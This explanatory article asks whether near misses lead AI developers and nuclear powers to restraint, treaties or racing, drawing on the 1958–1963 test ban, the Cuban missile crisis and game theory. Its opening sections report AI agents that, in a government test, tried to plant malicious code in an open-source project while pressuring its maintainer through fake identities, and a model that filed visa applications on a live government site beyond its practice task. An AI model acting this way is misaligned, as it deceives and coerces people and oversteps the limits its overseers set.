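# Near misses and restraint: whether close calls lead AI developers and states to hold back or cooperate

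## What a near miss is and what it could change

A near miss, or close call, is an event that could plausibly have caused grave harm and caused little or none. One took place in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave a cybersecurity challenge to a number of AI agents: AI systems that take actions with software tools over many steps, with little human direction. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, one agent went beyond the exercise, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project, and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test runs and found no resulting harm. (The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so nobody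 should read those numbers as a failure rate for commercial products.)

A near miss may lead rivals, whether nuclear states or companies training competing AI models, to hold back, warn one another or sign an agreement. It may also lead them to keep quiet or hurry. Much of the hope for cooperation on dangerous technology depends on near misses having the first effect. We can check that hope against the record, from the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to the AI agent incidents of 2026.

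### Near misses, accidents, crises and warning shots

An accident causes the harm that a near miss only threatens. A crisis is a period when decision-makers face a serious threat, have little time to act and do not know how it will end. It can contain several near misses, as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did, and still end without an accident. A warning shot is an event, such as an accident or a near miss, that makes a larger future danger visible to the public and to decision-makers. A near miss that stays secret is therefore not a warning shot.

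A milder case shows the difference between a near miss and a warning shot. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that the AI company Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a United States government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. It is hard to see how this could have ended in grave harm, so it is a poor example of a near miss. It may still be a good warning shot, because the same tendency to work around obstacles would matter far more in a system with more dangerous tools.

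Aviation draws the plainest line between an accident and a near miss, which it calls a "serious incident". The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, defines a serious incident by circumstances indicating that an accident nearly occurred. The difference between the two "lies only in the result", in the wording that LVNL, the Dutch air traffic service, reproduces in *ICAO severity classifications for occurrences*. Hong Kong's accident investigators, the AAIA, refer instead to a high probability of an accident. They judge this by taking the most credible way the event could have escalated and asking how effective the remaining defences were. If few or no defences were left, the event was a serious incident. The July test shows how much information this method requires. One man's refusal stopped the malicious code, but an outsider cannot tell from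 the refusal alone whether a second reviewer or an automatic scan would have caught it later.

The line between incidents and near misses also blurs when a breach does little damage but could have done more, because the same event then fits both categories. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) scores one such case, an exposed database at a platform for AI agents. It rates the actual harm at 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, and the harm that would have followed if someone had exploited the weakness at 4 to 5. Both scores are right, but who has to be told about the event depends on which one is used.

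### What official definitions count

Official definitions disagree on whether a near miss counts as an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reserves the word "incident" for actual harm. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event that leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to any of these is an AI hazard. Hazards include near misses but also AI-related risks in general, so the category groups a disaster that someone averted with minutes to spare with a design flaw that has never caused trouble.

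*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main texts and finds that the European Union's AI Act likewise ties a "serious incident" to harm that has happened. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and fifteen days otherwise. California's law on the most capable models, SB 53, has four triggers, and three of them require harm. The fourth applies even if no one is harmed, when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in an evaluation that the developer designed to elicit it. New York has adopted California's definition in place of an earlier draft that tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

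The AI Incident Database, a public archive, has broader criteria and includes "near harm" events. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, where only the surroundings prevented a collision. According to Eurasia Review, voluntary guidance from three United States agencies in October 2026 instead defines a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without an instruction from an operator or an attacker. This definition is useful for near misses because an investigator can establish which boundary the agent crossed without guessing what might have happened next.

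The disagreement affects which events get reported. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that OpenAI notified European authorities after its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while California officials said the same breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. It recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues for the same change on the grounds that other security-critical sectors already count near misses and precursors as incidents. But a better definition does not settle everything. Gomez and colleagues included a near-miss criterion in their procedure for deciding which events deserve an international response, but when they tried it on ten cases, it excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin that they had themselves labelled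 a near miss.

### From holding back to signing, and the opposite

Restraint means not doing something that one could do and would gain from, such as testing a weapon or training a larger model. The weakest form is unilateral restraint, in which one party stops without a promise from its rivals and may start again at any time. In tacit restraint, rivals hold back because each sees the other doing so, without a stated agreement. Tacit restraint is more stable because a party that breaks it can expect the other to follow, but it works only for conduct that a rival can observe.

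The next step up is a confidence-building measure, a practice such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons or capabilities. Sharing news of near misses is one such measure. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the record of a workshop, includes a suggestion for a database of international security incidents caused by foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many AI products run. It also mentions an earlier proposal by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for an agreement on incidents with autonomous military systems, especially at sea and in the air. Joint commitments and formal agreements rank above these measures. A joint commitment is a public promise, binding or not, that two or more rivals make together. A formal agreement is a signed text with stated obligations.

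The responses are ordered by how firmly each ties the parties to one another, not by how much it limits them. A hotline, for example, places no limits on the parties, while a company that halts all training on its own gives up a great deal for as long as the halt lasts. Some halts are hardly restraint. A developer that stops a test to repair a broken enclosure would probably have done so even if it had no rivals.

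A near miss can also lead developers or states to conceal what happened or to arm faster, and arming faster can be rational. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which the winner takes nearly everything, and concludes that a warning shot will not slow the race by itself. In a simplified version of the reasoning, let D be the loss each side would suffer in a disaster. A side puts the chance of a safe outcome at p if it finishes first and at q if its rival does. Its expected loss from disaster is (1 − p)D if it finishes first and (1 − q)D if its rival does, so finishing first reduces that loss by (p − q)D. If the side trusts both systems equally, this reduction is zero, and it stays zero even if a scare doubles the side's estimate of D. If the side trusts its own system more, as developers tend to, the reduction grows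 with D, so a scare gives it more reason to hurry.

The argument compares going first with going second but leaves out the case in which nobody goes, which a larger D makes more attractive. That option is open to the rivals only if each can trust or check the other. Even within the model, a warning shot matters if it is severe enough to bring in outside liability rules, or clauses that oblige the winner to share its gains, because these change what the racers stand to win and lose.

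### Five links between a close call and lasting cooperation

A near miss produces lasting cooperation only if five things happen. Someone must notice it, and those who know of it must disclose it to the rival or the public. The people who hear of it must see it as a danger rather than as proof that the safeguards worked. Both sides must then respond, and they must keep to that response after the fear has faded. Even if each step had a 70% chance of happening, independently of the others, all five would happen only about one time in six.

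Near misses are hard to notice because they leave no victim to complain. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the filters an event must pass to enter a public database. The first requires that harm occurs and that someone can detect it, so a near miss may fail there. The later filters favour dramatic, novel cases with vocal, English-speaking victims. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries look for near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, but fewer people have cause to report when nothing visibly breaks.

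A company that discloses a close call risks lawsuits and embarrassment, and a state that does so shows its rival a weakness, or a capability that the rival did not know about. So far, the law does little to overcome these disincentives. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which covers civilian AI and relies on public information up to the end of August 2026, credits only 6 of 24 countries with relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and 7 with arrangements for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. Badly designed reporting duties can make matters worse. If developers must report every event that contradicts their own safety claims, they have a reason to claim as little as possible, as *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* concedes about its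 own proposal. Aviation encourages disclosure by investigating near misses without assigning blame, and GovAI suggests that regulators pilot a safe harbour for developers who report early and candidly.

The third link can fail even when everybody has the facts. People can read the maintainer's refusal in July as evidence that human review works, or that a single tired volunteer could have let the code through. Experiments have found that people often take a near miss as reassurance. The AAIA's question about remaining defences is a useful corrective because it shifts attention from the good outcome to how much stood in the way of a bad one.

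If only one side responds to a near miss with restraint, it falls behind and has a reason to stop. The rival may fail to respond because it blames the event on the other's carelessness, because it reasons as the racers do in the model above, or because it cannot see that the other has held back. Any restraint that remains can weaken over time. Memory of the event fades and new leaders arrive who did not live through it, while holding back still means giving up advantages, perhaps larger ones as the technology improves. A formal agreement has some protection against this in its inspectors, its meetings and the embarrassment of leaving, whereas unilateral restraint depends on the continuing will of one party. Firmer responses will probably last longer, but this is a prediction to test against the historical record.

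### Telling cause from sequence

The historical record is an unreliable guide to how often close calls lead to restraint or cooperation. People remember certain close calls because agreements followed them. If five out of a hundred close calls had led to agreements and histories discussed only those five, a reader would conclude that close calls always lead to agreements, when they had done so one time in twenty. The record also omits secret close calls, and the direction of the resulting error is uncertain. Secret close calls cannot have influenced public opinion, so including them would probably lower the rate at which near misses lead to treaties. But they may have led a frightened commander or laboratory director to change a procedure without telling anyone, in which case the record understates quiet restraint.

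Restraint may also follow a near miss without being caused by it. The treaty that banned most nuclear tests came within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, but governments had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. Three tests of causation help in cases like this, though none is decisive alone.

1. Was the measure already under discussion? If so, the near miss did not supply the idea. It may still have supplied the occasion, and the thing to look for is a change in the timetable, the terms or the positions of those who had been blocking the measure.

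2. Did both sides change course? If only one did, the event has produced unilateral restraint at most, and pressure from a regulator, the public or the rival may explain even that better than a change of mind. If both did, something else that affected both, such as the expense of continuing, remains a possible cause.

3. What happened after similar events with no agreement? This is the nearest thing to a control group that history offers. "Similar" has to mean comparable in how close the disaster came, how widely people knew of it and how the rivals stood towards each other beforehand; otherwise the comparison may only show that friendlier rivals sign more treaties.

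## 1958–1963: the test moratorium and the Cuban missile crisis

The longest pause in nuclear testing of the early Cold War began without a near miss. From November 1958 until the end of August 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped exploding nuclear weapons without a signed agreement. A year after the pause ended, the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war, and within ten months they had signed two agreements.

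### A halt without a signature

Fear of radioactive fallout did much to bring about the moratorium. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three countries between 1953 and 1958. The American "Bravo" test of 1954 had a yield of 15 megatons where the testers had expected 8. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of one of them. Bravo was an accident rather than a near miss, and testing continued for four more years. But the accident fed a worldwide protest movement, and President Eisenhower felt the pressure. He told his advisers in May 1954, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers."

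The halt also required little sacrifice from either side. The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing, days after finishing its most extensive test series yet, according to a history in the Marshall Islands nuclear archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation. In Washington, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had just advised that the United States would lead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would preserve its advantage.

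Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) to withhold US tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. If the negotiations produced an agreement, the United States would extend the halt a year at a time, provided that inspection was working and wider arms control was making progress.

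The moratorium nearly failed in its first week. All three countries rushed through final tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union kept testing after the talks opened on 31 October. On 7 November, in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) declared that these Soviet tests released the United States from its offer to suspend testing. But he continued the suspension "for the time being", and the Soviet tests stopped.

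After that the promises weakened. In August 1959 Moscow pledged not to test unless the Western powers did, according to Papers Past's *Atom Tests*, a New Zealand press report. Four months later Eisenhower (1959) let the American promise lapse in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*. He said the United States was free to resume testing and promised only to announce its intention first. For the next twenty months the halt rested almost entirely on tacit restraint, and it held even though the Pentagon constantly pressed for new tests.

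Negotiators meanwhile tried to turn the halt into a treaty but could not agree on inspections. Washington wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes, while Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, regarded them as spies. American data released in January 1959 made the problem look worse than it was, because Air Force analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The secrecy around their work hid the error for years. Even so, by the spring of 1960 the two sides had only to settle the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests, and they had a chance to do so at a summit in Paris in May. They lost that chance after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory on 1 May.

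The moratorium ended during the next confrontation, over West Berlin. The Soviet military had been pressing Khrushchev to resume testing. On 30 August 1961 his government announced that it would, and it carried out the first test on 1 September. The CIA (1961) judged that a Soviet air show, a halt to troop cuts and a larger defence budget had failed to move the West, and that testing must have looked like a more forceful way to show strength. The Soviet Union broke its 1959 pledge by resuming, since neither the United States nor Britain had done so. The British Foreign Office said, in a statement preserved by Papers Past, that the Russians must have been preparing the tests while still negotiating at Geneva.

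That remark points to a weakness in tacit restraint. The Geneva experts had studied how to detect explosions, not preparations for them, so one side could prepare to break the halt while its rival did not. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest explosion in history. Kennedy, who had succeeded Eisenhower, ordered underground tests within days but tried diplomacy before he resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as all three nuclear powers had exploded in the atmosphere in the six years to 1958.

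### Three close calls on 27 October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missile bases in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and readied forces for an attack. He and Khrushchev each wanted the other to give way, and both knew that pushing harder raised the risk of a war neither wanted. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this kind of contest as brinkmanship. On 27 October three things happened that neither leader had ordered.

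The first was the loss of a U-2 photographing Cuba. Christopher Klein, writing for History.com, recounts that the Soviet general Stepan Grechko gave the order to fire when he could not find the only commander authorized to give it. The missiles killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The White House heard within hours, and Kennedy resisted pressure for immediate military action. The next day Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, told the Soviet commander in Cuba that his forces had been "too hasty". Both governments therefore knew about the shoot-down almost at once, but the telegram was top secret, so the Americans could not learn from it that Moscow disapproved.

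Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, far from Cuba. The National Security Archive (2008), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reconstructed the flight from the work of the journalist Michael Dobbs. Captain Charles Maultsby was collecting air samples near the North Pole to monitor Soviet nuclear tests when the northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars. He crossed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka peninsula at about noon Washington time. Soviet fighters chased him but could not shoot him down. The United States sent up two fighters, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* explains that they carried only nuclear-tipped missiles because American forces were on high alert. American eavesdroppers followed the chase through Soviet radio traffic, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, did not hear that the plane was missing until 1.41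 p.m., more than an hour and a half after it had crossed the border. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided to a landing in Alaska.

The public learned of this flight the next day. Khrushchev (1962), in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, asked whether such a plane could not easily be taken for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step". In a published reply, Kennedy expressed regret and promised precautions. Neither man mentioned the nuclear missiles on the American fighters. As of 2008, the Air Force had not published its investigation, and its official history of Maultsby's unit described the flight as "100 per cent successful".

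The third close call involved B-59, a Soviet submarine armed with one nuclear torpedo. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make it surface, and that their crews did not know about the nuclear torpedo. When the submarine came up that night to charge its batteries, American planes flew low over it with searchlights and fired their cannons around it. In several of the submariners' later accounts, collected by the National Security Archive (2022), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed that war had started, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and calmed Savitsky before the order reached the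 torpedo officer.

It is uncertain how close this came to a launch. The men who describe the order did not witness the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but in his one public account, in 1997, he avoided discussing nuclear weapons or his own role. Even if the B-59 incident was the closest call of the crisis, it had no part in the agreements that followed in 1963, because hardly anyone knew of it. The submarine commanders left it out of the report they drafted for Moscow, a Russian journalist first published the story in 1995, and it became widely known only after a conference in Havana in 2002. Kennedy did not know of it, and nothing suggests that Khrushchev did.

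According to Buchleiter in *Crises as Catalysts*, American intelligence also missed more than a hundred tactical nuclear missiles that had already reached Cuba. The leaders who negotiated in 1963 had therefore had a smaller scare than historians now describe. It was still serious, and Kennedy (1962) wrote in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* that events had been approaching a point where they "could have become unmanageable".

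McNamara first responded to Maultsby's flight by recalling a second U-2 that was already on its way to the Pole, cancelling the sampling flights and ordering an investigation. The administration grounded all U-2 missions for a time and kept as quiet about the incident as it could.

### From the settlement to the treaty

In the letters of 28 October that settled the crisis, both leaders raised disarmament. Khrushchev wanted to keep discussing a ban on nuclear weapons. Kennedy suggested that "as we step back from danger" they should give priority to a ban on nuclear tests and to the problem of the weapons' spread. In a private letter soon afterwards, Khrushchev warned that the crisis "may repeat again" if the two leaders left explosive issues unresolved.

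The two sides' good intentions after the Cuban missile crisis did not settle their dispute over inspections. At the end of 1962 Khrushchev hinted that he could accept two or three a year. American officials wanted eight to ten, but Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Frightened by the crisis, the two sides had come within about two inspections a year of a comprehensive ban, but they could not close the gap. Khrushchev explained in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Until the late spring of 1963, he also rejected a limited ban that would still allow underground tests.

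Secret messages between Kennedy, Khrushchev and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, helped break the deadlock. In *American University Commencement*, a speech given in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy (1963) announced new talks in Moscow and said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other nations refrained too. Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt" and agreed to pursue the limited ban he had been refusing. He had answered one conciliatory step with another, much as the psychologist Charles Osgood had recommended in his theory of graduated reciprocal steps.

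The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), signed in Geneva on 20 June, then set up a direct hotline between the two governments "for use in time of emergency" and took effect the same day. The crisis had shown the need for one. On 28 October 1962, Kennedy replied to the broadcast text of Khrushchev's letter because the official text had not yet arrived. The hotline was a confidence-building measure that required neither side to give anything up.

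The Limited Test Ban Treaty required more, banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the text in late July, and their governments signed it in Moscow on 5 August. The treaty did not cover underground tests, so it did not require the inspections that negotiators had been arguing about for almost five years. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September.

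Both agreements followed earlier proposals. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* traces talks on guarding against surprise attack to 1954. By early 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union had each submitted a draft disarmament treaty that provided for rapid communication between heads of state. The United States had proposed limited versions of the test ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Buchleiter adds that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the Kennedy administration created in September 1961, had already helped draft a limited ban that needed no on-site inspection.

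### The case for the opposite lesson

The treaty ended atmospheric testing by its three original signatories, which benefited public health, but they kept testing underground. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground tests routine and so helped the superpowers continue developing weapons. France and China never signed. France held 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, and China, which exploded its first bomb in October 1964, held 22 more by 1980.

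Cameron (2020) reports in *What History Can Teach* that McNamara told the Senate the treaty could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, accepted it only on conditions about further testing and better monitoring. In November 1962, Kennedy had told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that the United States had got its way in Cuba "because it had superior conventional and nuclear forces", and that the West should strengthen both.

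The Soviet leadership could draw the same lesson from the losing side. It was far behind in missiles in 1962 but kept building through the 1960s, and in 1972 the first agreement on strategic arms froze the two countries at roughly equal numbers of land-based and submarine-based missile launchers. Some observers read the build-up as Moscow's real response to Cuba. In their view, it had backed down because it was weaker, and it built more missiles so that it would not have to back down again. Khrushchev's removal by his colleagues in 1964 gave his successors a further reason to draw this lesson, since Buchleiter lists his apparent capitulation to Kennedy among the causes.

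It is plausible that humiliation in the crisis motivated the Soviet missile buildup, but the evidence is mostly that the buildup came afterward. The Soviet Union was so far behind the United States that it had reason to build missiles even without the humiliation. Anyone who doubts that the crisis caused the test ban because talks had begun years earlier should also doubt that it caused the buildup, since the Soviet deficit predated the crisis too. The crisis could still have encouraged both. The treaty restricted where the superpowers could test but not how many missiles they could build, so a government could sign it out of fear of war and keep building missiles for the same reason.

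### What the crisis added

Both agreements had been proposed before October 1962, so the first test of whether the crisis caused them is what changed afterwards. The case is stronger for the hotline. Before the crisis it was one provision in drafts for general and complete disarmament, which had little chance of success, and eight months later it became a separate agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* says that the timing was "no coincidence", and the slow exchange of letters in October is concrete evidence for that judgement.

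In the summer of 1963, Khrushchev accepted a limited test ban that he had been refusing for years. Cameron argues that failure in Cuba persuaded him that confrontation could achieve nothing more as a policy. If so, the crisis mattered, but the close calls may not have. Khrushchev would have been responding to a defeat, and he might have suffered the same defeat had no U-2 gone astray. Fear of an accident and the failure of his gamble came in the same week, so it is very hard to say how much each contributed. The delay is also evidence against fear as a sufficient cause, because Khrushchev was presumably most frightened in October 1962 and went on rejecting the limited ban for another seven months.

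The second test is whether both sides changed course. The Soviets moved further on the limited ban, since the Americans had first proposed one in 1959. Bidgood, in *A New Nuclear Arms Race Is A Real Possibility*, warns that the link between the crisis and the later agreements is "more complex and less linear" than it seems, and Kennedy's record supports this. He had set up the disarmament agency and challenged the Soviet Union to a "peace race" a year before the missiles were discovered. The Americans mainly changed their tone, promised not to test first in the atmosphere, and became willing to accept less than a comprehensive ban.

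Both governments also had reasons to sign the treaty that were unrelated to Cuba. Kennedy feared a world of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and China worried him most. The Soviet Union wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, and the treaty made it harder for any non-nuclear country to develop them. Khrushchev's quarrel with China was growing worse in the same months. Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation in Moscow, believed Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate Beijing. The quarrel fits the timing of the Soviet change at least as well as the crisis does. The crisis probably made the two leaders more willing to negotiate, while their concerns about China and Germany gave them reasons to want this treaty.

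Similar events before Cuba that led to no agreement offer weak but useful comparisons. The Soviet downing of a U-2 in May 1960 ruined the negotiators' best chance yet of a test ban, and the Berlin crisis of 1961 ended the moratorium. Neither brought the superpowers as close to war as Cuba did, so it may be that only a very large scare has a calming effect. The closest match to Maultsby's flight is a smaller incident that Khrushchev mentioned in his letter to Kennedy of 28 October, when another U-2 had crossed the Soviet border near Sakhalin about two months earlier. Washington had blamed the weather and assured Moscow that it would not happen again.

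## 1962–2022: restraint without a treaty

Schelling, who analysed brinkmanship, also studied how enemies who distrust each other can both hold back. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), he and Morton Halperin argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, and that they can act on it through tacit restraint as well as treaties. This doesn't require goodwill, because a state can serve its own interests by not building a weapon its enemy would copy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that Schelling and Halperin saw arms control as an enlargement of military strategy.

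Osgood was more concerned with how to begin. In the scheme he published in 1962, one side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything, and invites the rival to reciprocate. The concession must be visible to the rival and too small to endanger the country making it. If the rival answers in kind, the next concession can be larger. If the rival exploits it, the first side retaliates just enough to restore its position and tries again later. Kennedy's steps in 1963 roughly followed this pattern. But a rival can accept a concession and give nothing back, and Osgood relied on falling tension to make that less likely. In the theory of repeated games, a rival can have reason to reciprocate even if tension does not fall.

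### When the threat of retaliation is enough

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made that theory famous with *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited people to submit computer programs to two tournaments, where the programs played the prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly. In this game each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. One of the simplest entries, "tit for tat", won both tournaments. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod concluded that selfish players can cooperate if they expect to keep meeting and care enough about later rounds.

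A short calculation shows how much they must care. In each round, two rivals choose between restraint and racing. Each receives R if both hold back and P if both race. If only one races, it receives T, the temptation, and the other receives S. The dilemma requires that T > R > P > S.

Suppose each side holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, and then races for ever. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. Let L be the number of rounds a cheat enjoys before the other side detects it and responds. Lasting restraint is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating brings T for L rounds and P ever after, which is worth [T(1 − d^L) + P·d^L]/(1 − d). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating if

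d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −2, the right-hand side is 2/4. The value players place on the next round relative to the present one, d, must then be at least 0.5 if detection takes one round and at least 0.84 if it takes four. Slow detection was the problem with the 1958–1961 moratorium, when one side could prepare its tests unseen.

A near miss can make mutual racing look worse. If it lowers P from 1 to −1, the threshold for L = 1 falls to 2/6, or 0.33. Two rivals with d = 0.4, who would have raced before the scare, can now hold back, but only while the fear lasts. If both know the round in which it will end, restraint may not even begin. Both will race from that round on whatever has happened before, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Restraint is easier to sustain if neither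 knows when the fear will end. If the fear has a chance f of fading in each round, d(1 − f) replaces d in the condition. At d = 0.4, restraint then survives only if f is at most one in six.

Whether restraint can hold depends more on the size of the prize than on the scare. The table gives the lowest d at which it can hold, first with the ordinary prize and then with a near-decisive one.

| Temptation and cost of mutual racing | Detection after 1 round | Detection after 4 rounds |
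|---|---|---|
| T = 5, before a near miss (P = 1) | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| T = 5, after a near miss (P = −1) | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| T = 21, before a near miss (P = 1) | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| T = 21, after a near miss (P = −1) | 0.82 | 0.95 |

With T = 21, only very patient rivals could meet the threshold, even after the same scare. These figures also assume that the victim can eventually punish the cheat. If the cheat gains a lead that no retaliation can undo, it never faces P, and no amount of patience is enough. Daley makes this point about AI, arguing that a race that might end in a durable monopoly may lack the basis for restraint that nuclear rivals found in their shared vulnerability.

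The result also depends on which payoffs the near miss changes. If each side concludes from it that racing is dangerous even when the rival doesn't race, T falls as well. With T at 3, cheating gains nothing and restraint doesn't depend on a threat. But a very large scare could push P below S, making racing together worse than being left behind. A threat to race forever would then stop being believable, and either side might resort to brinkmanship again by starting to race and daring the other to follow.

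Meeting the condition does not guarantee restraint either. Two rivals who both expect a race will race, however patient they are. They have to come to expect restraint together, and a close call that both can see may help them do so. A clear limit also helps. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a think-tank study of past attempts to limit weapons, argues that simple rules such as "no gas" work better than complicated ones because each side knows what to expect of the other.

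Real rivals also misjudge each other. In *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), George Downs and David Rocke examine how states respond when they must assess a rival's arming and intentions from imperfect intelligence. A state that retaliates at every suspicion will start arms races over false alarms, but waiting for proof gives a cheat more time. Threatening permanent retaliation makes the calculation simple, but it would be reckless between governments that misread each other.

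Tacit restraint is rare. CNAS finds some examples even during wars, and attributes them to fear of reprisal rather than to international disapproval. Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any soldier they caught with one. The bayonet was easy to give up, but CNAS considers military value the most important obstacle to any limit. Early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare and aerial bombing collapsed once commanders found them impractical in war.

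### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991

The largest case of restraint without a treaty began with a failed coup. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, mines and naval cruise missiles, meant for use on or near a battlefield. In August hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. American intelligence noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet rocket forces during the coup, according to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, and Washington was unsure who controlled the arsenal. The Soviet republics were moving towards independence, and tactical weapons looked the easiest to steal. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* reports that the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, an opposition coalition with an armed wing, had already tried to seize nuclear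 weapons and failed.

President George H. W. Bush asked his advisers for proposals in early September and announced his plan on the 27th. The United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stock of nuclear bombs for aircraft by about two-thirds. Gorbachev replied on 5 October, promising to destroy nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, and to move naval and anti-aircraft nuclear weapons into storage. He also took 503 long-range missiles off alert and halted nuclear tests for a year. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed these pledges and added to them.

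The exchange looks like Osgood's scheme, but less of Bush's plan depended on reciprocity than Osgood would have expected. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, only Bush's proposals for talks and for what became the START II treaty depended on a Soviet response. Moscow and America's closest allies heard of the plan just hours before the speech.

The United States put speed ahead of verification because it feared stray weapons more than Soviet cheating. A treaty with inspections would have taken years, and the Soviet Union dissolved three months after Bush's speech. A warhead was also safer in a guarded Russian depot than in an unstable republic, even if the United States never verified that it was there. By the spring of 1992 the Russian military had withdrawn its tactical weapons from all other countries. Gorbachev had also proposed negotiating a binding,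 verifiable treaty, but the United States was not ready to do so.

Haste made the cuts hard to measure, because the pledges gave proportions rather than numbers and Moscow never published a precise starting figure. Corin cites estimates that the American stock fell from 7,165 in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, and the Soviet and then Russian stock from between 15,000 and 21,700 to 3,590. On that basis Corin puts the weapons withdrawn at perhaps 17,000, which fits only the lowest estimate of the 1991 Soviet stock. Sokov and Potter say at least 25,000. Either total would be a deeper cut than any nuclear treaty has achieved.

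The two governments also disagreed about what they had promised. The Americans took "central storage" to mean depots far from the bases that held the ships and aircraft, while the Russians took it to mean depots under the defence ministry's nuclear department, some of which were at those bases. In 2007 the head of the department said Russia could put the weapons back on its ships "if necessary".

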